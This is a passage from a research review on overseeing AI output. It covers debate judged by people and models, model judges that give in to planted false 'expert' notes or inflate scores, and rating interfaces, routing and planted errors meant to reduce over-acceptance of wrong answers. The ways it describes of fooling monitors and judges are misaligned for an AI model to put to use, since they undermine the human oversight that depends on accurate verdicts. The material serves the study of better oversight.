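Combining independent verdicts also seemed to help. Groups that voted after reading a debate reached 62.5% accuracy, and weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised this to 65.3%. Discussing the case did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Each judge in these groups formed a view before hearing the others, unlike reviewers who all see the same pre-filled verdict.

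### Replacing the person with a model judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, but a model can judge debates instead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes using model-judged debates to produce training rewards. It also cites Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four kinds of oversight in games between models. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised model grew stronger.

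In Carro and colleagues' study, debate did not reliably help model judges. When the judges had no beliefs planted in them, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger judges already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so it could improve their accuracy only a little and might mislead them.

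The researchers also tested panels of model judges, giving some judges a true belief about the subject and others a false one before they discussed the case. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and in panels of identical models, those with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in seven-judge panels that mixed different models. A developer who uses several copies of one model as a jury may therefore get agreement without any gain in accuracy.

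Model judges can also be too generous when they work alone. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models to grade how well passages from search results answered a query. On a four-point scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of the passages higher than human assessors had. When they could choose only "relevant" or "not relevant", they overrated 19% to 45%. They were about as confident in their mistakes as in their correct grades.

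Some of the cues that misled the models resemble those that mislead human raters. The models graded a barely relevant passage higher when it was expanded without changing its meaning, or when a meaningless sentence containing the query's words was added. They often gave only a low or middling grade to a sentence that answered the query in different words. The models had three to eight billion parameters and judged relevance, not truth, so larger model judges may not overrate wrong answers to the same extent.

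Model judges with tools to check the work can still be swayed by what others tell them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four model judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to see whether another model had completed a task. After recording each judge's own verdict, the researchers repeated the test with a note claiming that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had originally been correct, depending on the judge and the kind of task.

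In one case, the task was to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The model judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the work because the note said it was incomplete. In 67% to 75% of their mistaken reversals, the two Claude models in the study likewise investigated about as thoroughly as before and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. Other models classified the reversals, so these shares are approximate. The Claude judges also reversed themselves more often on cases they had investigated longer, though those cases may have been harder.

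This is a clear case of deference, but deference does not always lead to over-acceptance. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success did. The reverse was true on the fifth, a set of programming tasks. A model judge that sees an earlier reviewer's complaint may therefore reject good work, much like a human judge who believes every critique.

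The most effective remedy that Brown and colleagues tried was an instruction to treat earlier reviews as unreliable and decide from the evidence. For one of the Claude judges, it cut the share of right verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%, because it led the judge mostly to discount the note rather than test it.

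## Which changes to the rating interface reduce over-acceptance?

A rating interface can hide a machine's verdict, show its sources, split an answer into pieces or make the rater wait. Any of these changes might reduce the number of wrong answers raters accept just by making them stricter, so the number of right answers they reject matters too. Few studies report both rates. Several report how accurate people were when an AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong, but those figures don't separate the two errors. A rater who follows a wrong verdict accepts a wrong answer if the AI labeled a false sentence accurate, and rejects a right answer if it labeled an accurate sentence false.

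### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The fullest test on paid raters is by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who also ran the bonus experiment described earlier. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three raters trained in fact-checking had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the gold label.

The AI fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so a split of 18 to 12 gave a confidence of 60%.

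The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers combined their ratings by majority vote. But the AI did poorly where its own runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The size of the gain follows from

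gain = share of sentences sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those sentences).

Here that is 280/1,918 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

Routing also sends raters the sentences where they can help most, since the AI was wrong about two in five of these and only one in eight overall. However, raters don't see the errors the AI makes confidently. The figures imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences, 125 of which raters never saw, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

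### What to show beside the sentence

Jain and colleagues then compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without AI help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work, always with warnings that it could be misleading. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for some of the groups. The 45% is not in the paper but follows from the other figures in its row.

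| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence only | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The above, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Write-ups for both possible verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

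Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Adding the AI's confidence did not prevent this, nor did showing only the overall verdict and its confidence. The interface labelled 65% confidence as "low", so these raters were over-relying on verdicts labelled low-confidence. A verdict shown on its own also seemed to lower accuracy when it was wrong, but that result just missed statistical significance.

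Search results with selected quotations were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so raters did not see invented quotations like those that had misled people in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Raters could also use the quotations to reach a different conclusion from the AI's.

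This result is uncertain. The quotations' advantage over the unaided group had a p-value of 0.023, and with nine such comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low nearly one time in five. The quotations were not significantly better than the display with reasoning and verdicts, and they made no significant difference among raters who had been offered the bonus. Jain and colleagues don't report how many false sentences raters accepted or how many accurate ones they rejected, so we can't tell how much of the gain in accuracy came from reduced over-acceptance.

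Raters also spent longer on each sentence with every display than they did without help, and longest when they saw only search results.

To combine this display with routing, the researchers collected more ratings from people who could see the quotations. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. That is two percentage points higher than routing with unaided raters, but the two results are not directly comparable because the unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, while the new round was open to people who had taken part before.

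### Practised raters

In the last round, Jain and colleagues used the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience of fact-checking. Between the first round and this one, the accuracy of unaided raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on all sentences and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

The quotations no longer helped. Routing reached 90.3% overall with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations, a difference of about four sentences. The display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence was now harmful, because raters who saw it were right on only 70.0% of the 280 sentences.

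Practised raters may have become so good at finding evidence that the AI's selection no longer helped them. A verdict that is right 60% of the time is also less useful to someone who is right 74% of the time alone than to a beginner. But the quotations may have helped less in the earlier round than they seemed to. Nobody assigned raters to practise, so some of the apparent improvement could come from better raters being more likely to return. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who tests a display on new raters can't assume it will still help those raters months later.

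### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing aims to change how people treat advice without changing the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 online workers, who received advice from a simulated AI but did not rate its answers. The workers saw photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and picked a replacement for it. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

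The two ordinary interfaces showed the advice and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Of the three forcing interfaces, one made people choose before they saw the advice, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one made them click a button to see it.

When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary interfaces and 48% of the time with the forcing ones. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary interfaces and 27% with the forcing ones, compared with 49% for people who judged the same meals without AI. But across all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with both kinds of interface, at 56% and 57%.

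Those averages imply that people followed right advice about 72% of the time with the ordinary interfaces and 67% with the cognitive forcing ones. Forcing therefore seems to have cut the acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points and of right advice by about five. Signal detection sensitivity (d′) rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, which would mean that people got better at telling right advice from wrong as well as becoming less willing to accept advice overall, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. Zhu and colleagues take the less favourable view that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance.

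Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing interfaces, so their study provides no evidence that committing to an answer first works better than a 30-second wait. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, people who judged first were initially much more accurate, but they lost most of that advantage after seeing the AI's wrong verdict.

People rated the forcing interfaces as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not significant. Across the interfaces, people who gave higher ratings for trust and liking did worse when the AI was wrong. A developer who chooses the interface that raters prefer could therefore choose the one with which they miss more errors. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026)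 warns that too much friction can overload people and make their work worse.

The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such work more. Among those who enjoy it less, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved about equally at identifying the ingredient, so the gap appeared only in the harder task of also choosing the best replacement.

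A developer could apply the same idea to pre-filled verdicts by hiding each one until the rater has entered her own. The idea is harder to apply when the rater is judging an answer directly, because she would have to work out the solution before reading it. That takes longer and may not help. In Recchia and colleagues' study, a small group who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers were no more accurate on average than people who had seen them.

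### Evidence or explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, also found that verdicts with explanations were risky. They paid 80 crowdworkers to check claims written to be hard to verify, half true and half false. The task was close to ordinary rating work, except that people rather than a model wrote the claims. GPT-3.5 supplied the explanations and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

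| What crowdworkers saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | Not given |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | Not given |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, crowdworkers were right about 74% of the claims with an explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with neither. Explanations saved a lot of time, but crowdworkers who read a wrong one did worse than those who saw only the claim.

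Half of the claims were false, so accepting or rejecting all of them would score 50%. The rise from 59% to 73% with the passages therefore probably reflects better detection. But both figures are averages over true and false claims, and Si and colleagues don't give the two error rates separately.

Showing people explanations for both sides made them less likely to accept GPT-3.5's mistakes, but it also removed much of the benefit they got when GPT-3.5 was right. In 42% of the reasons people gave, they had chosen the more convincing side. In another 27%, the two sides agreed, sometimes because GPT-3.5 failed to argue for its assigned side. A more capable model would give readers fewer such clues.

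Si and colleagues conclude that adding an explanation to the passages had no benefit. But the figures in the table imply that people who saw both were right about 77% of the time, more often than any other group. With only 16 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of a few points. The paper has stronger evidence of the risk. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw both did worse than people who saw only the passages, although that difference was uncertain too.

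### When hiding the verdict pays

In all three studies, people who saw less of the AI's conclusion, or saw it later, did better when it was wrong and worse when it was right. Whether overall accuracy improves therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that a change raises accuracy by G points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by D points when the AI is right. If the AI is right a share q of the time, the change improves overall accuracy only if

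q < G / (G + D).

| Change | AI right | AI wrong | Improves accuracy if AI is right less than | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing instead of immediate advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | 72% to 67% | 8% to 27% | 79% of the time | Taking advice |
| Passages instead of an explanation (Si and colleagues) | 87% to 79% | 35% to 54% | 70% of the time | Paid fact-checking of human claims |
| Two explanations instead of one (Si and colleagues) | 87% to 73% | 35% to 56% | 60% of the time | Paid fact-checking of human claims |
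| Quotations without reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | 86% to 79% | 45% to 64% | 74% of the time | Paid rating of model output |

These thresholds are rough, because they assume that people would behave the same way with a better or worse AI, but they help explain why showing quotations without verdicts worked well on the routed sentences, where the AI was right only 60% of the time. On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the same formula suggests that hiding its verdicts there would have lowered accuracy.

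A developer might still prefer to hide the AI's verdicts. Under the same assumptions, hiding them on the full set would be worthwhile if a rater's mistake did more than about 2.5 times as much harm when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Mistakes made when the AI was wrong may well be worse for training, because they put the AI's own errors into the data with human approval.

### Claims and marked errors

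Raters can also check smaller pieces of text for errors. In the interface tested in *DxHF* (2025), a language model splits each of two answers into factual claims. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that claims less relevant to the user's request appear fainter, and that a rater can select a keyword to see every claim about it in both answers. The rater can also return to the full text before choosing the better answer.

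In a test with 160 crowdworkers, the interface improved the accuracy of their preferences by an average of 5% and added 18 seconds to each comparison. This test is the closest match to the pairwise ratings used in RLHF. Raters who must choose one of two answers can't improve their accuracy by becoming stricter, so the gain is better evidence of discernment than a rise in rejections would be. The gain doesn't show that they noticed more false claims, though, since one answer can be better than another for many reasons.

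If the 5% means five percentage points, 1,000 comparisons would yield about 50 more correct preferences for five extra hours of work. At $15 an hour, each additional correct preference would cost about $1.50. But the display depends on a model to extract the claims and judge their relevance. If the model drops a claim or fades an important one, the rater may miss an error she would have seen in the full text.

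Other interfaces ask raters to mark the exact words that are wrong. This gives developers more information than a single score, but it can produce many false alarms. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts reviewed 20 marked passages for each of three types of error and found that slightly over half contained no error. The researchers suspect that annotators marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source. The experts reviewed only marked passages, so their review doesn't show how many errors the annotators missed.

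Marking also works poorly for omissions, as *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) points out. A rater can mark a wrong dose but has nothing to mark when an answer leaves out a drug warning. A separate question about missing information would at least prompt her to look for it.

### Highlights and step-by-step displays

Highlights can speed up checking without making people better at it. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions. When highlights linked facts in the answer back to the question, students decided about 15 seconds faster but were also more inclined to believe the answer was right. This suggests that highlights lowered their threshold for accepting an answer.

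*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that designs that colour-code each word or phrase by its estimated factuality affected people's trust and how easy they found it to check an answer. Neither measure shows whether people caught more errors.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors that 125 unpaid student volunteers made when checking solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive displays that kept the problem beside the solution, summarised the key numbers, and gave each variable its own colour.

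| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays were significantly better than ordinary text at helping students judge solutions and find faulty steps. Differences in time between pairs of displays were not significant.

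However, nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution unread would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any of the groups. The first column therefore doesn't rule out that the displays merely made students stricter. The second column is better evidence, because a student who rejects a solution on suspicion still has to guess which of its four to seven steps is wrong. Each display was tried on only about 31 correct solutions, so the study provides little evidence about how often students reject correct solutions.

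The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, step identification and time, so at least some of these overall tests are probably misreported, though the pairwise comparisons are separate tests. The displays also changed several features at once, and nobody tested which ones mattered.

The model that built the displays worked from solutions in which the planted error was already labelled. In ordinary use, it wouldn't have that label and might hide a mistake while redrawing the solution. Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting explanations as numbered steps made model judges worse at catching errors on similar problems. This can be consistent with Zhou and colleagues' result, because they tested people and took care to preserve each error. Their students may have benefited from seeing each number next to its source, which made it easier to check, rather than from the division into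 steps.

### Planted errors with feedback

Planted errors (answers known to be wrong, mixed into the ordinary work) can correct a rater's inflated view of the model if she learns which ones she missed. They could also deter careless work, but the argument for that here is based on arithmetic, not an experiment.

Planting errors makes it much more likely that a careless rater gets caught. Let c be the cost of a check, d the chance that it finds an error, and s the share of ratings that are planted errors. If a rater can't tell planted errors from ordinary answers, checking pays when

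penalty for missing a planted error > c / (s·d).

If a check costs $2.50 and finds half of the errors, and 5% of the answers being rated are planted errors, the penalty for missing an error needs to exceed $100. It had to exceed $5,000 in the earlier example, which used random reviews and a model that was right 98% of the time, because most reviews would cover correct answers, where the rater had no error to miss. A $100 penalty is still far more than a typical task pays.

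Planted errors also let a developer measure the false positive rate, but this takes many of them. If a rater accepts 40% of wrong answers, the developer needs about 92 planted errors to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. If one in every 20 ratings has a planted error, that means 1,840 ratings, or 92 hours at three minutes each. Pooling results across raters to compare two interfaces is therefore more practical than assessing one person in her first week.

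If the developer plants only errors, raters can avoid every penalty by rejecting more answers. They also have good reason to reject more, because more of the answers they see are wrong. With 5% planted errors and a model that is right 98% of the time, the share of wrong answers is nearly 7% instead of 2%. The developer therefore needs to plant correct answers too, including some that look doubtful, and tell raters when they wrongly reject one.

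The most useful errors are also the hardest to plant. Anyone can swap two digits, but the errors that Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers mostly missed required an understanding of the reporting rules, so planting similar ones takes someone who knows those rules. To test whether feedback improves detection, a developer could give it to a random half of the raters, then test all of them on new planted answers, both right and wrong, that require the same knowledge.
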